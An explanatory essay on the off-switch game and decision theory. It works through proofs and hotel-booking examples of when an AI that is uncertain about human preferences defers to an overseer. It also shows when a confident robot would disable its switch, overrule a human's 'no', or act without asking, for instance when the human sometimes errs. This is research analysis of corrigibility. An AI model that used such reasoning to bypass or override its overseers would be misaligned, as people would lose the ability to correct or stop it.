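# Decision rules other than expected utility and the proofs that an AI will defer to humans

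## The off-switch game and what a decision rule is

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of the worry in AI safety that a capable machine might keep people from turning it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a robot in this model will let a human stop it if it aims at whatever the human wants, is unsure what that is, and can trust the human's answer. The proof also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, which is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Economists and philosophers have developed a number of alternatives, mostly with human choosers in mind. A robot that followed one of these might still defer to the human, but it might instead switch itself off or go ahead without asking.

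### Expected utility and its rivals

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth retells an example of the robot's problem from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the game's four authors. Rob is an AI assistant that can book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice, but does not know how much she would like it. If not booking is worth 0 to Alice, Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her.

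The numbers on the scale are utilities. A utility measures how good an outcome is according to the person whose preferences count, in this case Alice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to assign these numbers using three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, we find the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero point and the size of the unit remain a free choice, as they do for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so we can set "not booking" at 0.

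Probabilities are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how likely the agent takes each possibility to be. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an outcome that option $A$ might have and $p_i$ is its probability. For the hotel this average is the midpoint of the range, 10. If Rob maximises expected utility and can only book or not book, it books.

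That is one decision rule, meaning a procedure that takes an agent's options, beliefs and values and returns the options it may choose. Another rule, maximin, ranks options by their worst outcome and ignores the probabilities. The worst outcome of booking is −40 and the worst outcome of not booking is 0, so under maximin Rob does not book the hotel, although nothing about Alice or about Rob's beliefs has changed.

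Expected utility owes much of its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They considered an agent with preferences among lotteries and showed that it acts as a maximiser of expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when those preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
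- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles, in the same proportion, with a third leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

Since the theorem holds in both directions, an agent that chooses among lotteries in any other way must violate at least one of the four axioms. Transitivity is the hardest to give up. An agent that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with what it started with, but less money. Each of the other three axioms has serious critics.

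Some preferences seem to violate completeness. Someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood may prefer neither, even after a small rise in army pay. If that person considered the two careers exactly equal, any rise would make them prefer the army. So this looks like a real gap in the ranking, which incomplete preferences allow. Continuity implies that a gamble between death and a ten-dollar gain is acceptable if the chance of death is small enough. Many people balk at this, though according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. An agent with lexicographic utility, which ranks its values in strict order of priority and uses a lower one only to break ties among the higher, violates continuity.

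The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. His example uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays 2,400 dollars whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the sure 2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100, which paid 2,400 dollars under both options, pay nothing under either. The options are now a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars and a 33% chance of 2,500, and many of the same people choose the 2,500. Independence rules out this switch, because both options changed in the same way. The usual defence of the switch is that the first choice offers a guarantee, which is worth something beyond its average payoff. Risk-weighted rules allow for this by letting an agent give bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

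Imprecise probabilities challenge a different part of the theory, its use of a single probability function to represent a person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses an example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability below 1/3. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give black a probability above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both preferences. One response is to represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions and look for a decision rule that works on the set. Maxmin expected utility, for example, rates each option by its lowest expected utility over the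 set, and it yields the choices that most people make.

Philosophers also debate causal versus evidential decision theory, but that is a separate dispute. Its standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a thousand dollars in plain view. Evidential theorists take only the closed box because they count their choice as evidence about what it contains. Causal theorists take the thousand dollars as well because their choice can no longer affect the contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, both sides maximise expected utility but use different probabilities to calculate it. The rules that matter for the off-switch game replace expected utility itself, whether causal or evidential.

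### The game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Stephen Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so it can have a reason to resist being turned off even without a survival instinct. Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it has been turned off.

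Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the worry into a game with two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering some action $a$, which would bring the human a utility of $U_a$. The human can tell whether $U_a$ is positive or negative, even if she could never write her preferences down. The robot cannot; it has only a probability distribution over the values $U_a$ might take. There is no conflict of interest, because the robot's payoff simply is the human's utility. The robot moves first and has three options:

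1. It can act, doing $a$ at once and bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
2. It can defer, which means proposing $a$ and waiting while the human approves or rejects it.
3. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would approve | Payoff if the human would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Defer | $U_a$ | 0 |
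| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

The human's answer matters only in the middle row. In the model, a rational human approves when $U_a$ is zero or more and rejects when it is negative.

In the hotel example, acting has an expected utility of 10 and switching off has 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and says yes, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, higher than either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring is never worse than the alternatives for an expected-utility maximiser facing a human who never errs.

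A robot that is sure of its goal, by contrast, has nothing to gain from a working off switch. Suppose Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and thinks she turns down good hotels one time in twenty because she is busy. Asking her is then worth 9.5, while booking is worth 10. If she never made a mistake, asking and booking would be worth the same. In general, a robot that knows $U_a$ and expects approval with probability $p$ gets $pU_a$ from deferring, which cannot exceed the larger of $U_a$ and 0. If the robot considers $a$ worthwhile, it has a reason to disable the switch as soon as it suspects that the human might press it wrongly.

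Uncertainty about the goal does not solve this problem by itself. A robot that is unsure what Alice wants, and cannot find out, behaves the same as one that is sure she wants the average, so it books. Asking Alice helps because her answer carries information about $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human switching the robot off with lightning doing so. Lightning turns the robot off whether its plan is good or bad, so the robot has good reason to protect itself against lightning.

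### Binding and advisory answers

In the original off-switch game, the robot is switched off if the human rejects its proposal and does $a$ if she approves. This is a *binding answer*, which takes effect automatically. With an *advisory answer*, the robot hears her approval or rejection and then chooses again, by its own decision rule, between acting and switching off. Neth draws this distinction in a footnote. A switch that cuts the power is binding, while a typed instruction to stop is closer to advisory because the running system has to read it and then act on it.

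The original result holds either way. Alice never errs, so if she says no, booking would make her worse off, and a Rob that maximises expected utility would drop the plan even if it were free to go ahead.

The two versions come apart once her answer can mislead. In another of Neth's examples Rob is more confident about the hotel, which is now worth somewhere between −10 and 90, again with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. If the answer is binding, deferring comes to

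$$0.9 \times 0.98 \times 45 \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.02 \times 5 = 39.68$$

because she approves a hotel she likes with probability 0.9 × 0.98, for an average of 45, and approves one she dislikes with probability 0.1 × 0.02, for an average of −5. That falls just short of 40, so Rob books without asking.

If Alice's answer is only advisory, Rob loses nothing by asking, since it will book in any case. After a no, it estimates a roughly 85% chance that Alice dislikes the hotel. But booking a hotel she dislikes would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while following a mistaken no would leave her 45 worse off, so booking still comes out ahead by nearly 3. Rob therefore overrules her, which Neth rightly counts as no improvement on never having asked.

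When answers are advisory, a robot can go wrong by disregarding the answer it hears, as Rob does, or by preferring not to hear it. An expected-utility maximiser that is certain to update its beliefs correctly never has a reason to turn down free information, but under some other decision rules an agent can do better by its own standards if it chooses without the information. Decision theorists call this information aversion, and it is the main way a change of decision rule can undermine deference in the game.

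### Where the question came from

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell treats the off switch as a first case of a much broader proposal for designing machines. Under this proposal, a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and it should start out unsure what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Russell argued that, at least in simple cases, such designs can be "provably beneficial under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions", meaning that people can expect to do better with the machine than without it, whatever they want. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* goes further, presenting uncertainty about human preferences as crucial to provably beneficial systems of any level of intelligence and citing the off-switch result in support.

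Neth's objection concerns the part Russell put in brackets. The proof requires a robot that maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the textbook rule, and has perfect access to what the human prefers. Neth notes that designers could have good reasons to build a robot that doesn't maximise expected utility. They might want a system that pays special attention to the worst case, or one that can cope when there is too little evidence for exact probabilities. A referee suggested that if such systems are dangerous, people should do without them. Neth replied that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want an AI that acts for them to be so too. The reply has some force here because the robot's whole job is to serve the human's preferences. If Alice would never take a gamble herself, Rob doesn't serve her very well by taking it for her because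 the average outcome looks good.

Other papers relax other parts of the model. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send her preferences to the robot as a message, from which the robot estimates her utilities. They also allow for pairs of options that she cannot rank, so the preferences the robot has to learn may be incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes an instruction to shut down or carry on in every act the robot might take. Non-Archimedean utilities are those that violate continuity.

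Neth spends only two paragraphs on the alternatives to expected utility, and in the worked example of a robot that refuses to defer, Rob maximises expected utility throughout. Neth does show that the guarantee of deference no longer holds under these alternative rules, because agents that follow them sometimes avoid information. But a robot without the guarantee may still defer, depending on the particular rule and, as the hotel figures suggest, on whether the human's answer is binding.

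## Why an expected-utility maximiser defers, and what the proof assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an expected-utility maximiser never does worse by deferring to a human who never errs. Rob's choice to ask Alice about the expensive hotel is one case of this result.

### The incentive to defer

Their proof works with a single quantity, Δ, which is the expected utility of deferring minus the expected utility of the best alternative. Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the human approves an action worth $U_a$ to her. Deferring brings $U_a$ if she approves and 0 if she rejects, so

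$$\Delta = E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] \;-\; \max\{E[U_a],\,0\}$$

where $E$ is the average under the robot's current beliefs. The subtracted term is the value of acting or of switching off, whichever is higher. The robot defers when Δ is positive and has no reason to choose either way when Δ is 0. When Δ is negative, it acts or switches itself off.

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper assumes a rational human, who approves exactly when $U_a$ is at least 0. It shows that Δ is never negative, and that Δ is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to $U_a$ being above 0 and some to its being below 0.

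To see why, separate what the action might gain from what it might lose:

$$G = E[\max\{U_a, 0\}] \qquad L = E[\max\{-U_a, 0\}]$$

$G$ is the average gain, with every harmful case counted as 0. $L$ is the average loss, written as a positive number, with every beneficial case counted as 0. The three moves then have simple values:

- Acting brings the gains and the losses together, so it is worth $G - L$.
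- Deferring is worth $G$, because the human lets the beneficial cases through and stops the harmful ones.
- Switching off is worth 0.

It follows that

$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L,\; 0\} = \min\{L,\; G\}$$

If the robot would otherwise have acted, asking raises expected utility by $L$, the average harm that the human prevents. If it would otherwise have switched off, asking raises expected utility by $G$, the average benefit that she lets through. Both are averages of numbers that are never negative, so Δ can't be negative. If $U_a$ could be either positive or negative, $G$ and $L$ are both positive, so Δ is too, which completes the proof.

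In Russell's example, $G$ is 18, the value of asking Alice, and $L$ is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is 8. In Neth's example, the range is −10 to 90, so $G$ is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, $L$ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and Δ is only 0.5.

The theorem therefore covers a robot that is nearly sure its plan is good, but such a robot has very little to gain by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for beliefs that follow a bell curve and found that it grows with the spread of the curve and falls as the mean moves away from 0. Δ is about 0.4 standard deviations when the mean is 0, about 0.08 when the mean is one standard deviation from 0, and less than 0.01 when it is two standard deviations from 0. The small size of Δ matters little if the human is perfect, because the robot defers whenever Δ is positive.

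### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to a known result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces an earlier version to two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

Suppose an agent has a finite list of acts and is unsure which of finitely many states of the world is the true one. State $s$ has probability $p(s)$, and act $a$ has utility $u(a,s)$ in that state. The agent can choose now, or it can first run a free experiment and then choose. Exactly one of the possible results $e$ will occur. Choosing now is worth

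$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

An agent that runs the experiment replaces $p(s)$ with $p(s \mid e)$, the probability of the state given the result, and then picks the act that looks best. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization. Viewed from beforehand, the whole procedure is worth

$$V_{\text{learn}} = \sum_e p(e)\, \max_a \sum_s p(s \mid e)\,u(a,s)$$

Good's theorem is that $V_{\text{learn}}$ is at least as large as $V_{\text{now}}$. For the proof, write $g(a,e)$ for the contribution that act $a$ makes to expected utility through the cases where the result is $e$:

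$$g(a,e) = \sum_s p(s \text{ and } e)\,u(a,s)$$

Since $p(e)\,p(s \mid e)$ is just $p(s \text{ and } e)$, the two values become

$$V_{\text{learn}} = \sum_e \max_a g(a,e) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e g(a,e)$$

Let $a^*$ be the best act without the experiment. For each result $e$, the best act given that result contributes at least as much as $a^*$, because $a^*$ is one of the candidates. Summing over all results gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if $a^*$ would still be among the best acts whatever the result, in which case the experiment could not have improved the decision.

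Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't lower the total, because the total is the sum of what the states earn. But if the government also dislikes inequality across the country, the regimes that look best within Alabama and within Wyoming may leave an unacceptable gap between the two. Good's proof likewise needs a decision rule that values a plan as a sum of separate contributions, one for each result. Expected utility does this. A rule that gives up the independence axiom may not, and an agent that follows it can find that the choices it would make after learning form a plan it dislikes now.

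The proof also requires the possible findings to exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a clock face with sixty unmarked positions, on which you can read the hand only to within one position either way. You can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or another that pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" looks two-thirds likely and you buy the losing ticket. The same happens at every position, so you would do better not to look. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the findings overlap. Alice's answers meet the requirement even over a bad telephone line, because "it sounded like yes" and "it sounded like no" exclude each other.

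When the human is perfect, the off-switch game fits Good's theorem. Rob has two acts, booking and not booking, and the experiment reveals whether $U_a$ is at least 0. Rob would book only after a yes, so learning the answer first is worth $G$. Deferring is also worth $G$, so Δ is exactly the value of the information in Alice's answer, and the 2017 analogy holds in full.

### When the human can be wrong

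Now let Alice give the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her, and let her answer be binding. She lets a beneficial booking through with probability 1 − ε and a harmful one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G - \varepsilon L$$

In Neth's hotel example, asking Alice has an expected utility of 40.5 − 41ε, where ε is the probability that she gives the wrong answer. Booking outright has an expected utility of 40. The two are equal when ε = 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Rob thinks Alice is more likely than that to give the wrong answer, it maximises expected utility by booking without asking.

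More generally, the robot stops deferring when ε exceeds the smaller of $G$ and $L$ divided by their sum. How much error it tolerates depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with about what the human wants:

| Possible value of the hotel | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Δ, no errors | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
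| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

The last row illustrates Neth's claim that, for any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will act without asking.

Neth points out that people lie about their preferences, deceive themselves about them and misstate them for strategic reasons, so errors of this kind can occur even when the connection is good. Designers could try to build a robot that ignores these possibilities, but it would have a false picture of human psychology. For example, Neth says it would play the negotiation game Diplomacy badly.

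The 2017 paper had already considered human error, in a milder form. Its authors observe that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They went on to study a "noisily rational" human, who approves an action with probability

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

The number β measures how error-prone she is. When it is close to 0 she is almost always right, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. In between, her mistakes cluster where little is at stake. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that

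$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled at random, as by lightning. The other term is the benefit of being overruled by someone whose answers track the value of the action, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues likewise found in their signalling version that the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone once the human's rationality is limited.

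How much error Rob tolerates depends heavily on which mistakes Alice makes. If she is noisily rational about Neth's hotel, so that she errs less often when more is at stake, Rob keeps asking her until her overall error rate reaches nearly 8%. That is more than six times the threshold for errors that are equally likely whatever the stakes. At that rate, she still approves a hotel worth 45 about 999 times in a thousand, and most of her mistakes concern hotels that would make little difference to her.

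Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the formula for human error. They showed that five numbers settle the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good for the human, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that she answers correctly in each of those two cases. In terms of $G$ and $L$, deferring beats acting when

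$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{bad}})\,L \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{good}}\,G$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$ is the chance that she approves a harmful action and $\varepsilon_{\text{good}}$ the chance that she rejects a beneficial one. The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the benefit she blocks.

In Neth's hotel example, Rob's reason not to ask Alice comes almost entirely from the chance that she rejects a good hotel. If Alice approved half of the bad hotels but never rejected a good one, deferring would still be worth 40.25 and Rob would still ask. But rejecting one good hotel in fifty is enough to make Rob book without her. An overseer who says no when in doubt therefore gives a confident robot more reason to bypass her than a lenient one does, so human caution may not make the arrangement safer.

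Rob may be right not to ask. If a robot has good grounds for thinking that its plan is excellent and that the human's objection would probably be a mistake, following the objection would leave her worse off on average. Neth accepts this where the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make robots safe even though nobody can write down exactly what people want, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a robot could stop climate change with a plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is fairly sure people would accept this and slightly doubts that asking would reveal their true preferences, so it goes ahead without asking.

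Neth's argument shows that the guarantee depends on the prior, but it doesn't show how often a robot would fail to defer in practice. With a broad prior like the one in Russell's example, Rob would still ask even if Alice were wrong three times in ten. Designers might therefore try to make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the effects of this by simulating a robot that serves customers with varying tastes and receives a noisy estimate of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

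### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

A Rob that refuses to ask Alice is not a counterexample to Good's theorem, though it may look like one because it seems to turn down free information. Rob satisfies every condition of the theorem, but the answer it turns down is binding, so it couldn't book if Alice said no.

Ahmed and Salow have a useful way of setting this out. Instead of asking what an agent should learn, they ask how its act could depend on the answer to a question. With a yes-or-no answer, Rob has four possible plans:

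- book whatever Alice answers
- book only if she says yes
- book only if she says no
- book in neither case

An expected-utility maximiser that hears an advisory answer and then decides will carry out whichever of the four plans was best before it heard the answer. Those plans include the ones that ignore her, so hearing the answer can't lower Rob's expected utility, which is Good's theorem again. But if the answer is binding, deferring commits Rob to the plan of booking only if she says yes.

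Rob can still follow three of the four plans in the binding game. Acting at once amounts to booking whatever Alice answers, switching off amounts to booking in neither case, and deferring amounts to booking only after a yes. He can't book only after a no, but that plan would be the best of the four only if Alice were wrong more than half the time. At lower error rates, Rob therefore expects to do equally well in both versions.

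The 1.2% threshold in Neth's hotel example also applies to both versions, since it is the error rate above which Rob would rather book even after being told no. Neth concludes that the link between wanting information and deferring is weaker than the 2017 paper suggests. Under other decision rules, the choice a robot makes after hearing an answer can differ from the plan it would have picked beforehand, so the two versions can lead to quite different behaviour.

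### A rational human who knows less

Alice can also mislead Rob without making a mistake. In the original game she knows the action's exact value, but a capable AI will often know things about its own plans that the human does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation and looked for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

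In one of their examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that suits only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
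|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always asks. The human should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The payoffs in the four cases are then 0, 0, −1 and 5, which average 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code can at worst fail harmlessly, while the newer code might crash the computer. If the human answers as before, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best policy available to the pair, and under it the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

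Garber and colleagues also proved that the original result still holds if the human knows everything the assistant knows, even when neither knows the full situation. But in some of their games, giving the human more information, but not everything the assistant knows, makes the assistant defer less.

### The premises

In the game, the robot's payoff is by definition the human's utility. The guarantee that an uncertain robot will defer depends on five more premises, though the binding and advisory versions do not need exactly the same ones.

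1. The robot ranks its options by expected utility. Both proofs compare averages, and Good's also relies on expected utility being a sum of separate contributions from each result.

2. The robot updates correctly and is certain that it will, and it is equally certain that it will then choose the best act. Only the advisory version needs this premise, since a robot bound by the answer has nothing left to decide. Neth shows that without this certainty, even an expected-utility maximiser can have reason to refuse free information.

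3. The human is reliable, in the sense that she approves exactly when the action is worth at least 0 to her. This takes knowledge of what the robot is about to do as well as sound judgement. Some errors are tolerable, but how many depends on the robot's prior.

4. The information is free. If asking takes up Alice's time, Rob should accept a cost of up to 8 units of utility in Russell's example but no more than 0.5 in Neth's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a warning that *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats as a condition in its own right: the human's answer must be the robot's only source of the information. A robot that could learn the same thing elsewhere might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

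5. Asking leaves the options and the stakes as they were. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film comedy in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. Neth notes that Rob's question could similarly change what Alice wants. A binding answer violates this premise by design, because it takes away the option of booking after a no. The loss costs Rob nothing if Alice is always right, but once she can err it becomes the reason not to ask.

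## When the human never errs, most decision rules still defer

The original off-switch result holds under a weaker assumption than expected utility maximization. If Alice never errs, Rob can tell without weighing one possibility against another that asking is at least as good as booking or switching off.

### Comparing the options case by case

Let $U_a$ again be what the hotel is worth to Alice. Since she lets through only a booking that is good for her, asking pays

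$$\max\{U_a,\, 0\}$$

in every case. Booking pays the same when the hotel is good and less when it is bad. Switching off pays the same when the hotel is bad and less when it is good. So if $U_a$ could have either sign, asking statewise dominates both alternatives, meaning that it is at least as good however the uncertainty turns out and better in some case. No probabilities enter into this, so the argument applies to any rule that respects statewise dominance, even one that distorts probabilities or does without them.

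What dominance implies for Rob depends on which version of the principle a rule satisfies. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin 1979) distinguishes several. Under a weak version, a rule that allows some option must also allow any option that is at least as good in every case, so it always permits Rob to ask. Under a stronger version, known as admissibility, a rule may never choose a dominated option, so Rob has to ask. A third version excludes an option only if another is strictly better in every case. It does not rule out booking, because asking and booking are equally good whenever Alice likes the hotel.

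If the answer is advisory, Rob chooses again after hearing it. In every remaining case, booking is at least as good as switching off if Alice said yes, and worse if she said no. A rule that respects dominance therefore lets Rob follow her answer, and if Rob foresees this, Rob can count on the same payoff from asking as before.

Asking no longer dominates if the question spoils a surprise and Alice enjoys the hotel less, or if she sometimes refuses a good plan because she lacks information, as the human does in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example.

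### Schlee's theorem

Economists reached a similar result in a more general setting. In 1988 Peter Wakker showed that an agent that violates the independence axiom will sometimes refuse free information. Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, asked whether this can still happen when the information is perfect, meaning that it settles all the uncertainty that bears on the choice. Schlee made three assumptions about the agent:

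- It ranks lotteries by a continuous numerical score.
- It gives the same score to any two lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.
- It values a prize equally whichever lottery the prize came from. Decision theorists call this consequentialism.

Given these assumptions, the agent's preferences obey a weak dominance axiom if and only if there is no decision problem in which it prefers to choose before learning. The axiom requires that replacing each prize in a lottery with one at least as good never lowers the lottery's score.

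One direction of the proof resembles the argument about Rob. An agent that learns the state first can pick the best act for that state. In every state, its prize is then at least as good as the prize from any act it could have fixed in advance. By the dominance axiom, learning the state first therefore scores at least as high as fixing any of those acts.

For the other direction, suppose an agent violates the axiom by scoring some lottery higher than another that is at least as good in every state. If it learns the state before choosing between the two, it will take the better prize every time and end up with the lottery it scores lower, so it prefers not to learn the state. Under Schlee's assumptions, then, an agent that refuses perfect information in some decision problem must violate dominance.

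Alice doesn't give Rob perfect information in this sense. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, Rob learns only the sign of $U_a$ from her decision, so after a yes the hotel might be worth 1 or 60 to her. The sign is enough when there are only two acts to choose between, because it determines which is better.

A yes or no from Alice is no longer enough once Rob has a third option. Suppose Rob could also book a cheaper hotel that is certain to be worth 15. If Alice says yes to the expensive hotel, it could still be worth anything from 0 to 60, so neither hotel dominates the other, and her answer is now imperfect information. For the argument to work again, she would have to tell Rob which of the three options she likes best.

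### Why information aversion needs a fallible answer

Replacing expected utility with another rule that respects dominance does not make the theorem fail unless the human's answer is also fallible. Neth treats information aversion and misleading answers as separate reasons why an AI might not defer. But on Neth's own account, risk-sensitive agents avoid information because they give special weight to the chance that it will mislead them, and a human who never errs gives no misleading evidence.

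Schlee (1990), in *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, had already found that perfect information never has negative value in the family of rules that includes risk-weighted expected utility, but that imperfect information sometimes does.

Neth's conclusion still holds in practice, since people do make mistakes. But the two reasons for doubting deference are connected, because making a robot risk-averse adds a problem only to the extent that its overseer is unreliable.

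### Testing the rules

The table shows how several rules score Rob's options in Russell's example, where the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 and Alice never errs.

| What the rule looks at | Book | Ask | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Largest possible regret (lower is better) | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Worst case | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Best case | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.3 × variance | −240 | −101 | 0 |
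| Chance of an outcome worth at least 50 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Risk-weighted expected utility isn't in the table, but it favours asking as long as its weighting function $r$ is strictly increasing, because any improvement with positive probability then raises an option's value. Maxmin expected utility at least permits asking, because asking has the highest expected utility under every probability function in the set.

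**Minimax regret** chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a given case is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that case. Asking Alice gets the best available payoff in every case, so its largest regret is 0.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives an example in which this rule favours checking even when checking loses a lot of value. A bakery's delivery robot has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 in the good case and −10,000 in the bad one, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. Opening the box to count first reduces the value of the outcome by 4,999. The largest possible regret is 10,000 for carrying on or going back but only 4,999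 for counting, so the robot counts. An expected-utility maximiser that thought either case at least 51% likely would not count. Likewise, a Rob that minimises regret would give up as much as 40 to ask Alice about Russell's hotel, compared with 8 for a Rob that maximises expected utility.

But regret also depends on which other plans are available. Halpern and Leung add a plan with twice the gains and twice the losses of carrying on. The largest regret from counting then rises to 14,999, while the largest regret from carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot now carries on without counting, even though it doesn't choose the new plan. If counting were free, it would tie with carrying on after the new plan was added, so the rule would still permit the robot to count.

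Advisory answers raise a further difficulty. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that minimax regret has no standard version for choosing again once data have arrived. The rule starts without a prior, so it has none to update. One could update every possible prior, but if the data could have arisen in any state, the result is again every possible prior, and the agent has learned nothing. This does no harm when Alice is perfect, because a no excludes every case in which the hotel is good, and Rob can drop those cases. But if she might be wrong whichever case holds, her answer excludes none of them, and Rob learns nothing from it by updating this way.

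A Rob that looks only at the worst case, a rule called maximin, finds asking and switching off equally good, so it may switch itself off when asking could only have helped. The lexicographic version of maximin, which Maskin also studies, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst cases, then the third-worst and so on. With finitely many cases, a Rob using this version asks.

A rule that ranks options only by their best case is more worrying, because it ties asking with booking and so allows Rob to bypass Alice. Both ties disappear under the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a fixed weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. As long as both weights are positive, asking scores strictly highest. With equal weights, for instance, booking scores 10, asking 30 and switching off 0.

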